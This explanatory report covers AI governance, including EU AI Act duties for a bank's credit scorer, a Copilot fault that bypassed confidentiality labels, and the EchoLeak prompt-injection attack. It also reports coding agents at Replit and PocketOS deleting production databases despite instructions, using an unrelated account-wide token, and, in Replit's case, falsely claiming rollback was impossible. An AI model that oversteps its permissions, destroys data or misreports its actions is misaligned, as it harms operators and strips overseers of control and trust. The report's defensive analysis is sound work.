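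Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start have a further exemption. The Act's high-risk duties apply to them only after a significant change in their design. According to the Omnibus, the sale of the first unit counts, so later copies of the same model are exempt too. On this reading, a bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 that another bank first bought in November 2027, and have no duties under Articles 26 and 27 as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but there is no such deadline for private lenders. Drift does not end the exemption, because it can occur without a change in design.

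One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The risk management standard was still a draft when the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described it.

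Official guidance is also incomplete. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, with a reporting form. It has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a voluntary template for the provider's monitoring plan. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to write guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26, but sets no date for them.

### A bank with a credit-scoring system

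Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that is new enough for all these duties to apply. The system reads the application form, the customer's account history and a credit bureau's report, and returns a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank has set it to recommend refusing loans to applicants who score below 600, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

| Question | Where the answer should be | Evidence the provider holds | Evidence the bank holds |
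|---|---|---|---|
| Data | DPIA, instructions for use | Origin and content of the training data | Data feeds, contracts, access permissions |
| Actions | Instructions for use, FRIA items 1 and 5 | Intended purpose, built-in oversight functions | The cut-off, software settings, officers' overrides |
| Failures | Provider's risk file, FRIA items 3 and 4 | Test results, faults that other customers reported | Complaints, refused applications |
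| Detection | Provider's monitoring plan, bank's own monitoring rules | Performance data from several lenders | Repayment records, logs |

Both organisations could complete their documents and still leave out important information. For example, an applicant's chance of being wrongly refused depends on how well the score ranks applicants, which the provider tested, and on the cut-off of 600, which the bank chose. Perhaps neither organisation has calculated that chance. The bank could require the provider, by contract, to report error rates at the bank's cut-off for applicants like its own.

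Responsibility for the decision can also become unclear if the provider calls the score a recommendation but the officers treat it as the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. The bank should therefore record how often its officers depart from the recommendation. If they do so in only three cases out of 1,000, the system may be making the decisions, even if the FRIA describes human oversight.

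The bank also knows less than the provider about the system's failure modes. It receives the instructions for use but has no general right to see the full risk file, which the provider keeps for the regulators. The provider must tell deployers when it corrects a breach of the Act, but the bank may never hear about a fault at another bank that the provider considers minor.

Under the Omnibus, a company gets more help if it becomes a provider itself, as the bank would if it substantially modified the system or turned a general-purpose assistant into a credit scorer. The original provider would then have to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and allow technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A bank should therefore read the assistant's terms before converting it. An ordinary deployer needs the same information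 about failure modes and should ask for it in the contract.

Detecting malfunctions is even harder when outcomes take a long time to emerge. A customer may default more than a year after the bank approves the loan, but the Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months. Financial law may require the bank to keep them longer. Even if it doesn't, the bank should keep the inputs and score for each application until it knows the outcome and has had time to analyse it. The provider has no repayment data unless the bank sends it. Under Article 26, deployers must share information "where relevant", so the two organisations have to agree on what to share and how often.

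A bank has no repayment record for applicants it refuses, so a wrongful refusal is a silent failure. Under the Act, a bank fulfils its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Those rules are mainly meant to keep banks financially sound, so they give a bank more reason to look for bad loans than for applicants it refused who would have repaid.

If consumer credit law allowed it, the bank could test for this by lending to 400 randomly chosen applicants who score just below 600. Suppose the score implies that 10% of them, or 40 people, will default. If only 20 did, the score would almost certainly be too harsh on this group, because the chance of so few defaults would be below one in 1,000 if the score were right and defaults were independent. The test would take a year or more, and the bank would have to bear the losses. Monthly checks on the mix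 of applicants would show some kinds of drift much sooner, but could not establish whether the refusals were correct.

Testing whether the system makes more errors for one ethnic group requires knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects from such use. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows both providers and deployers to process this kind of data to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. One condition is that no other party may access the data, so the bank couldn't send the records to the provider for analysis, but it could run the test itself and share the totals. Article 4a does not require deployers to test for bias.

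### Duplication and the burden on small deployers

The bank in this example describes the same scoring process in its DPIA, in its FRIA and probably in files for its financial supervisor, and the provider describes the system again in its technical documentation. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real". According to the Omnibus itself, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but because of late standards and slow preparation by national authorities, not the duties themselves.

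A deployer can now avoid some repetition by referring to its DPIA, or copying parts of it, wherever the DPIA already meets a FRIA requirement. Smaller firms gained more as providers than as deployers, because providers of that size can use a shorter form for technical documentation and, in many cases, simpler quality management. As a deployer, a lender with ten employees still has to answer the same six FRIA items as a multinational bank, and it has less bargaining power to get test results from its provider.

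The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants to keep the duties. In its report on high-risk AI, FRA (2025) argues that assessing fundamental rights produces better technology and that rules must comply with those rights to build public trust. In the accompanying press release, its director welcomed simplification, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights" (FRA, 2025). The agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five countries. The interviews can show how these people approach assessing fundamental rights, but they can't establish that fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) prevent harm. Nobody can measure that until deployers have begun to complete them.

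Others think Article 27 demands too little. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), recommends that people carrying out a FRIA should have expertise in fundamental rights or ask for help. This would probably improve the answers, but it would cost a small lender proportionately more than a large one.

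The complaint about duplication is fair for descriptions, since one account of the data and the decision process could serve the DPIA, the FRIA and the supervisor's file. It is much weaker for monitoring. The provider can compare many lenders, while only the bank sees its own refusals and repayments, so some faults would go unnoticed if either stopped monitoring.

Small deployers would gain most if providers did more of the shared work. A provider could give each customer a partly completed FRIA that lists the system's inputs, known failure modes and error rates at several cut-offs. The lender would add details of its own applicants, cut-off and reviewers. Article 27 already lets a deployer rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases, and the final template could include a section for the provider.

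## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails it should not have read

A system may read more than its DPIA describes. In January 2026, customers found that Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising confidential emails despite the rules they had set up to prevent this.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Staff can ask it questions in a chat window called Copilot Chat, whose "Work" tab draws on their emails, files and meetings.

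### The fault and the dispute about it

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) on Office 365 IT Pros, a blog for administrators. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders seemed unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that a sent reply often contains the message it answers, so Copilot presumably read some incoming mail too.

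A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and Microsoft later told ITPro that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It did not say how many organisations the fault had affected. It is also unclear when the fault began, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. Thirteen days passed between the first report and the advisory, but outsiders cannot work out the full detection delay without knowing when the fault began.

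Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. The defence has some merit, because users had written the affected emails themselves and kept them in their own mailboxes, which made the fault much less serious than a leak to strangers.

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, replies that the issue is whether the AI was authorised to process the emails, and the customers' policies show that it wasn't. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells the kind of separate controls the article recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on buying them. The blog Office 365 IT Pros reaches a similar conclusion, insisting that "a policy is a policy", although it considers the exposure of drafts less important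 because their writers haven't shared them with anyone.

The critics are right that a user's permission to read an email doesn't make it safe for Copilot to use it. Suppose a manager asks Copilot for an update on a supplier, and Copilot draws on a confidential draft about ending the contract. The manager skims the answer and emails it to the supplier. The manager was allowed to read the draft, but the organisation had excluded it from Copilot to prevent this kind of accident.

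### Why a configured policy is not evidence that it works

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on an email or file. Some labels also encrypt the content. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy is a set of rules that restrict what people or programs can do with sensitive material. In this case, the rule barred Copilot from processing the content of any item with a certain label. A label alone does not always block Copilot. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns that a file can carry the label "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label.

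Even a working rule covers less than its name suggests. Microsoft lists several limits in its documentation:

- The rule covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025.
- It does not cover calendar invitations.
- It cannot check the contents of a file that a user uploads into a prompt.
- A blocked item can still appear among the sources that Copilot cites.
- A change to the policy can take up to four hours to have any effect.

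Until a rollout in spring 2026, the rule also did not cover labelled files on a user's own laptop, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). Rules based on labels do not cover unlabelled sensitive material. Microsoft plans a control for such files and emails in Cowork, a newer Copilot tool, but not until January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

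An assessor can find these gaps by reading the documentation, but the January fault was undocumented. Customers had chosen the right settings, and Microsoft's code failed to apply them in two folders. An auditor checking the settings page in late January would have found nothing wrong, because the page showed what the administrator had chosen. Someone had to test Copilot itself by asking it about a labelled email in Sent Items. Office 365 IT Pros considers this an easy test that Microsoft could have run before release, since confidential messages routinely end up in that folder.

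### How to build a data-flow map

A data-flow map records a system's data sources, the recipients and the permission that allows each transfer. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), a template for public bodies, is a useful start. Its questions cover where the data comes from, how the organisation stores and deletes it, and who else receives it. It also suggests drawing a diagram and supplies sample answers about Copilot, which each customer has to adapt to its own settings.

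The map should begin with a small deployment. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), drafted an assessment for its own Copilot pilot of about 30 users and planned to revise it before any wider rollout.

Suppose a law firm in Dublin lets its staff use Copilot with their mail. The firm and its 90-day retention period are invented, but the rest of the map follows Microsoft's documentation.

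| Part of the map | The firm's entry | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The user's emails, calendar and chats, and every file the user can open | A test question about each source |
| Identity | The signed-in user's account, with all of that user's permissions | A list of folders and sites open to the whole firm |
| Exclusions | Emails labelled "Confidential" and sent since January 2025; mail from outside the firm is not excluded | Results of a recurring test |
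| Retention | Prompts, answers and citations, for 90 days | A search for an item older than 90 days |
| Logs | Prompts, answers and web search queries | A known test prompt, found in the log |
| Outside recipients | Bing, through web search; Anthropic's models are off | Logged queries and current settings |
| Outputs | Answers, draft replies and new files | The label on a file made from a labelled source |

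The third column matters as much as the second, because without it the firm would only be copying Microsoft's description of the product. Three entries need more explanation.

Copilot runs each prompt as the user who typed it, so it can't open a file that the user can't open. This is a sensible design, but many employees can open far more than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group permissions that nobody has reviewed for years. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on the effort of searching to put off curious employees. With an AI agent, searching takes employees little effort. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies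 introduce Copilot.

The law firm should therefore review its permissions before it turns Copilot on. A folder of salary letters that has been open to all staff since 2019 may have done no harm so far because nobody knew it was there. Copilot could find it when someone asks an innocent question about pay.

**Outside recipients.** Commercial customers get web search unless an administrator turns it off. When it is on, Copilot writes a short query based on the user's prompt and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In one example from Microsoft, a user asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product. The query contains the colleague's name and the words "decision about shipping Contoso product" (Contoso is a fictional company). Copilot sends this query to Bing even though the answer is in the company's own files.

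Microsoft removes user and company identifiers from these queries and promises not to use them for advertising or for training foundation models. But the queries fall outside its data protection agreement with customers, its commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, and its compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The HIPAA exclusion matters where clinicians use Copilot Chat. A law firm has particular reason to be careful, because a client's name next to the word "acquisition" can reveal a secret even if nobody knows who typed it. The firm could use Microsoft's option to turn off web search for work questions and leave it on for general ones.

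The second possible recipient is Anthropic, whose AI models Microsoft has added to Copilot. Anthropic handles the data as a subprocessor, a contractor working for Microsoft. According to Microsoft, the models were due to be on by default for most commercial customers from 7 January 2026. They were off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries, and their processing falls outside the European data commitment. A map that an American firm drew in December 2025 could therefore have been out of date within weeks, even if the firm changed no settings. Someone at the deployer has to read the provider's notices and update the map.

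Each Copilot answer creates a new copy of information from its sources. Microsoft stores the prompt, the answer and its citations, so deleting the original email doesn't necessarily delete the summary. Administrators can set a retention period for these records, and users can delete their own history.

Since July 2026, a file that Copilot generates inherits the highest sensitivity label among its sources. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) confirmed this with a report on a fictional acquisition. The label covers only the output, and Kusenberg notes that the DLP policy must still keep Copilot away from the source material. The firm should also check what happens when someone copies two sentences from a chat answer into an ordinary email, since this does not create a new file.

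### EchoLeak and the danger of combining three capabilities

The January fault involved no attacker, but EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, showed how an outsider might use a mail assistant to steal data. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry on it by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the vulnerability critical, at 9.3 out of 10. John recalls that researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

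In such an attack, the attacker generally places instructions for the assistant in material it will later read. When the user asks an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves this material along with private data, follows the attacker's instructions, and puts the private data somewhere the attacker can collect it. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, lists no known exploitation on the day of publication, when an official fix was already available.

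These attacks are possible because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved emails together, as text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the emails, but they can't guarantee that it always will. Permissions don't solve the problem either, because Copilot reads the data on behalf of a user who is allowed to see it, and the harm occurs when the data leaves.

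The software developer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the three capabilities that make this kind of theft possible when a system has all of them:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. An assistant with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it never reads untrusted content, an attacker cannot give it instructions, although it could still disclose something by mistake. If it has no outbound channel, an attacker might distort its answers but would not receive the data.

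This makes Willison's test easy to apply to a data-flow map. The first two capabilities come from the sources, and the third from the outside recipients and outputs. A mail assistant nearly always has the first two, because a mailbox is private and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. Each component may look acceptable to the team that approved it, so someone has to check the combination.

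One of the law firm's two main options is to remove the untrusted content, since Microsoft now lets administrators exclude external emails from Copilot's sources. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, notes that this setting is off by default. Turning it on would also exclude clients' emails, which the firm probably bought the assistant largely to summarise. An external message could still reach Copilot when a colleague forwards it, so the firm would have to test that case.

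The other option is to restrict the outbound channels by turning off web search and having a person approve each outgoing message. This keeps the assistant more useful, but it closes only the channels the firm knows about. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another flaw that could have allowed data theft, this time after a single click. A data-flow map drawn from the product's documentation would not have shown either flaw. The firm should leave the assistant off for the few mailboxes where a leak would be disastrous, such as those of lawyers working on a secret merger.

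The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. While the exclusion rule was broken in early 2026, a successful attack might have reached labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts that the rule normally keeps out of Copilot's answers. There is no public evidence that this happened.

### A recurring test with marker documents

A deployer can check an exclusion rule without seeing Microsoft's code. Office 365 IT Pros did this by writing a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The fix had already reached the organisation where the test was run, so the test showed only that the rule worked that day, not whether it had worked in the weeks before. Running the same test every day would be much more useful.

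It could work as follows:

1. Create marker emails and files about invented projects, and put one in each folder and storage location that the rule should cover. Each contains a code, such as "heron-4817", that appears nowhere else. The code goes in the body, because a blocked item's title may legitimately appear in a citation.
2. Before turning the rule on, ask Copilot for each code to confirm that it can find the markers. Bertram's tutorial begins with a similar baseline.
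3. Turn the rule on, wait at least four hours and ask again. Then repeat the questions every day, using an account with the same settings as ordinary staff.
4. Have a script search the answers for the codes. If a code from a protected marker appears, the script alerts a named person who has the authority to turn Copilot off.

The set should also include unlabelled markers, which Copilot ought to find. Otherwise a broken search function would look like a perfect exclusion rule. The law firm's expected results might be:

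| Marker | Label | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One email each in Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts | Confidential | The code never appears |
| A second email in each of those folders | None | The code appears |
| Calendar invitation | Confidential | The code may appear, because the rule does not cover invitations |

Since July 2026, Copilot has shown a standard message when a DLP policy blocks content, according to Microsoft (2026). The script can look for this message too, but the alert should depend on the code, because an answer could contain both the message and the forbidden text.

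Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. If a fault reveals the marker in only 30% of attempts, a firm that asks one question a day would miss the fault on 70% of days. With ten questions a day, it would miss the fault on only about 3% of days (0.7 to the power of 10), if the attempts were independent. In practice, similarly worded questions tend to succeed or fail together, so the firm should vary the wording.

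With a marker in Sent Items, this test would probably have revealed the January fault within a day or so of its start, so the firm would have known when it began. Customers reported the fault before Microsoft confirmed it, so Freestone goes too far in arguing that organisations had no independent way to know that the controls had failed. The marker test runs on Microsoft's platform, but the firm chooses the codes and judges the answers, which is the kind of independence that matters most.

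A pass shows only that the rule worked for these markers and questions. If the firm had planted markers only in the Inbox, it would have recorded a pass every day while Copilot was summarising labelled emails from Sent Items. The test also doesn't show whether staff label the right documents. Copilot can still read a confidential email that has no label, so the firm needs to check labelling separately.

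The test also examines only Copilot's answers, while the policy forbids Copilot from processing protected emails at all. Copilot could read a protected email and leave its contents out of the answer, and the script would not detect it. Logs may help. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends sending records of Copilot's activity to a monitoring system that looks for unusual access, though privacy rules may limit how closely the firm can inspect what its staff type. The logs also come from Microsoft, so a fault in its software could affect them.

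If the test fails, the firm knows that the rule is broken but not which real emails Copilot has used. It would have to search the stored answers and citations to find out, which is a good reason not to make the retention period too short. The test also doesn't show that Copilot can resist an attack like EchoLeak, because it uses an employee's direct question rather than instructions hidden in an incoming email. To check that, the firm needs security specialists to try to make a test account send out planted data, and it should repeat this check whenever Copilot gains a new source or a new way to send data out.

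## Coding agents that deleted production databases

Copilot's faults exposed information, but an agent that can run commands can also destroy it. In July 2025 and April 2026, two coding agents (AI agents that write and run software) deleted production databases, the live databases that a business runs on. Each agent had been told not to make destructive changes but had enough access to make them.

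### Replit, July 2025

Replit builds and hosts software from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with its agent. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. In the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings seems to concern invented data instead. In both accounts, the agent had been told not to change the code.

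Those orders were the only safeguard for the live data. The agent had direct access to the live records while experimenting with code because Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, Replit's feature for returning to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

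Any deployer should do the same, because an agent's account of an incident is weak evidence. The agent's much-quoted explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results is also weak evidence, because the model generated it afterwards, just as it generated the false statement about rollbacks.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV reported, promised a refund and a postmortem. The company announced several changes:

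- separate databases for development and production, with the agent limited to development by default;
- easier restoration of earlier versions;
- access for the agent to Replit's own documentation;
- a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

The separate databases matter most, because they protect the live records even if the agent ignores a freeze. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. On 20 July, after the deletion, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in such apps. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

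Recovery procedures also change. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback does not change databases by default, and a production database needs a separate restore. A customer who followed the 2025 procedure today might recover the code without the records, so operators should rehearse recovery.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, described what happened on 24 April 2026 in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to the post, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.

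To do so, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the company, and the production volume was gone within nine seconds.

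Crane argued that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and another option for third-party apps. A project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating it didn't make the choice clear.

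Narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. A token for changing a live site's domains would probably need access to production, where the database also was. To make such a token safe, Railway would have had to limit which operations it allowed as well as which environments it could access. Crane's complaint on that point still seems fair.

The backups appeared to have been deleted with the volume. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the Saturday helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

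Railway later recovered all the data, but by then the rental businesses had lost a working day. Railway keeps disaster copies at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway (2026) later announced a fix that lets customers undo a deletion through the API for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
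|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing without permission | Run no destructive git command unless the user asks, plus the project's own rules |
| Credential | The agent's normal access to the app's only database | An account-wide token from an unrelated file |
| Confirmation | Only the instruction to ask first | None through the API |
| Backups | Rollback worked, although the agent denied it | Seemed lost, but the host recovered the data |
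| Main technical change | Separate production database | 48 hours to undo a deletion |

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, because a missing database is hard to overlook. Other unauthorised actions can go unnoticed for longer. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Instructions and permissions

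In both cases, the control that failed was a written instruction to a language model. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is far worse than most git commands, but the rule's wording doesn't cover it because it isn't a git command. People would see that the rule's purpose covers both. Models often apply the rule that way too, but the deployer can't rely on them to do so.

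A service enforces permissions by checking the credential on every request and refusing anything the credential doesn't allow, regardless of what the agent has concluded about its task. If the token in that file had allowed only domain changes, the agent's mistaken plan would have led to an error message.

Some controls fall between the two. A coding tool may block commands that look dangerous, but the PocketOS deletion was an ordinary web request, which a filter could easily miss. A provider may also offer agents a fixed set of safe tools. Abdelwahab claims that the set on Railway's server for AI tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. An agent that can run commands and find a token can bypass the safe tools, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website.

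An assessor can sort these controls by assuming that the model will try the worst action each credential allows, then asking what would stop it. If only an instruction in the prompt would stop it, the assessment should record the action as possible. Deployers should still write good instructions, because they prevent many everyday mistakes that permissions cannot rule out, such as a clumsy but authorised change to the code.

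### How to build an action inventory

An action inventory lists everything a system can do. For each action, it records the scope, the largest possible loss, whether anyone can reverse it, the rate limit, the approver and the credential. A team can build one in five steps:

1. Find every credential the agent could reach, including tokens in old configuration files and in other projects on the same machine.
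2. For each credential, list everything the service would let its holder do. A description of the agent's task is a poor substitute, as PocketOS's "domain" token showed.
3. Fill in the scope, largest loss and reversibility of each action.
4. Apply least privilege by removing every permission that the task doesn't require. Set a rate limit and an approver for the rest where the possible loss justifies them.
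5. On a disposable copy of the system, try each forbidden action with the agent's own credentials, and keep the refusals as evidence.

Suppose a company sells booking software to 400 rental businesses. It wants an agent to fix bugs and update customers' web domains. Its inventory might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Action | Scope | Largest loss | Reversible? | Rate limit | Approver | Credential |
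|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | A separate working copy | €500 of lost work | Yes, from version history | None | None | Token for that copy |
| Delete test data | Test database with invented records | €100 to rebuild it | Yes, by running a script | None | None | Password for the test database |
| Change a domain | One customer per request | €300, one customer offline for a day | Yes, within hours | 5 a day | Support lead | Token for one domain, valid for 15 minutes |
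| Publish code | The live service | €500,000, if faulty code destroys records | Code yes, records only from a backup | 2 a day | Senior engineer | The publishing system's own, which the agent never receives |
| Delete the production volume | All customers | €500,000 | Only from a backup elsewhere | Not applicable | Two engineers, who do it themselves | None |

The rate limit caps the daily loss from wrong domain changes at €1,500 (five changes at €300 each), which the company can bear. But a rate limit can't prevent a disaster caused by a single action, so volume deletion needs a different control.

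The row on publishing code is easy to get wrong because the code the agent writes will run with a password for the live database, even though the agent itself doesn't have one. An engineer therefore has to read the code before it goes live. The company could also give the live service a database account that can't delete whole tables, which would reduce the damage if the engineer missed something.

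A claim that an agent's actions are reversible also needs evidence. On 23 April, PocketOS could truthfully have written "We have backups" in a risk assessment. A better entry gives the date of the last successful test restore, how long it took and whether the agent's credentials give access to the backup.

### When removing a permission beats halving the error rate

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose the booking company hasn't yet cleaned up its credentials, and its agent can delete the production volume. The agent performs 10,000 tasks a year. It makes an ordinary mistake in 1% of them, and each mistake costs €200. In one task out of 100,000, it deletes the live database, which costs €500,000.

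The ordinary mistakes cost 100 × €200 = €20,000 a year. The company should also expect 0.1 mistaken deletions a year, which adds 0.1 × €500,000 = €50,000. It could buy a better model that halves both error rates, or it could remove the permission to delete and have its engineers carry out the 12 legitimate deletions a year by hand, at €50 each.

| Option | Ordinary mistakes | Database deletion | Manual work | Expected loss per year |
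|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €20,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €70,000 |
| Halve both error rates | €10,000 | €25,000 | €0 | €35,000 |
| Remove the permission | €20,000 | €0 | €600 | €20,600 |

Removing the permission saves €49,400, while using a model that makes half as many errors saves €35,000 before subtracting the model's price. In general, if ordinary mistakes cost A a year, the disaster costs B and the manual work costs C, removing the permission saves B − C and halving the error rates saves (A + B)/2. Removing the permission saves more when B is greater than A + 2C, which is €21,200 in this example.

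The result depends on the deletion rate, which is a guess. Removal is the better choice only if the agent would delete the database more often than about once in 236,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the company would need roughly 708,000 tasks without a deletion, or about 70 years of work, but an engineer can check in a few minutes whether a token can delete a volume.

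Even if deletions were rarer, many small companies couldn't survive a single loss of €500,000, and that risk isn't visible in an average. The company can also remove the permission now and still buy the better model later.

### What six security agencies recommend

In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, recommends many of the measures that would have protected PocketOS.

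The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and the narrowest access its task allows. High-impact actions should require "just-in-time" credentials, which the organisation issues for a single job and which expire when the job ends. Services should check authorisation on every request, because an approval that was correct when the agent started may later be wrong. Agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

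In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also to "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't allowed to delete them. An inventory should therefore record who can ask for an action as well as what the agent can do.

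Under the guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate stakes and adds human approval for high stakes. It lists system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need human approval. In the booking company's inventory, the agent could edit code alone, but publishing it would need an engineer.

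Agents that check each other are a weak safeguard if they run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. Human approval can also fail if the request relies on the agent's assumptions. The PocketOS agent assumed that its deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked, "May I delete this unused staging volume?", a busy engineer might well have agreed. The request should instead show facts directly from the hosting service, such as "production, 400 customers, last written to three seconds ago". Crane adds that the agent must be unable to complete the confirmation itself, which rules out a box that any program can tick.

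The agencies' broadest advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They recommend giving agents little access at first, widening it in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before they give it to an agent.

The limit to low-risk tasks is prudent but hard to apply, because the risk may come from actions outside the task. PocketOS had given its agent a routine job in a test environment, which almost any manager would have called low-risk. A deployer should rate the risk mainly by the worst action in the inventory and give less weight to the task description.

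### What the UK's financial regulator expects

In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published expectations for agents that handle people's money. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, firms should be able to show that they understand:

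- how much autonomy their systems have;
- the risks these systems create;
- the controls needed to manage those risks in real time and under stress.

The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. A bank in PocketOS's position could not defend itself to the regulator by blaming its coding tool or hosting provider.

Firms must also prepare for customers who send their own agents. Albu reports that a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. The bank needs an inventory of the customer's agent for these payments, and it can obtain one only through the permissions it grants.

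In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes several ways to delegate authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The limits have to cover totals as well as single payments. An agent with a limit of £200 per payment and no daily cap could still send £10,000 in 50 payments.

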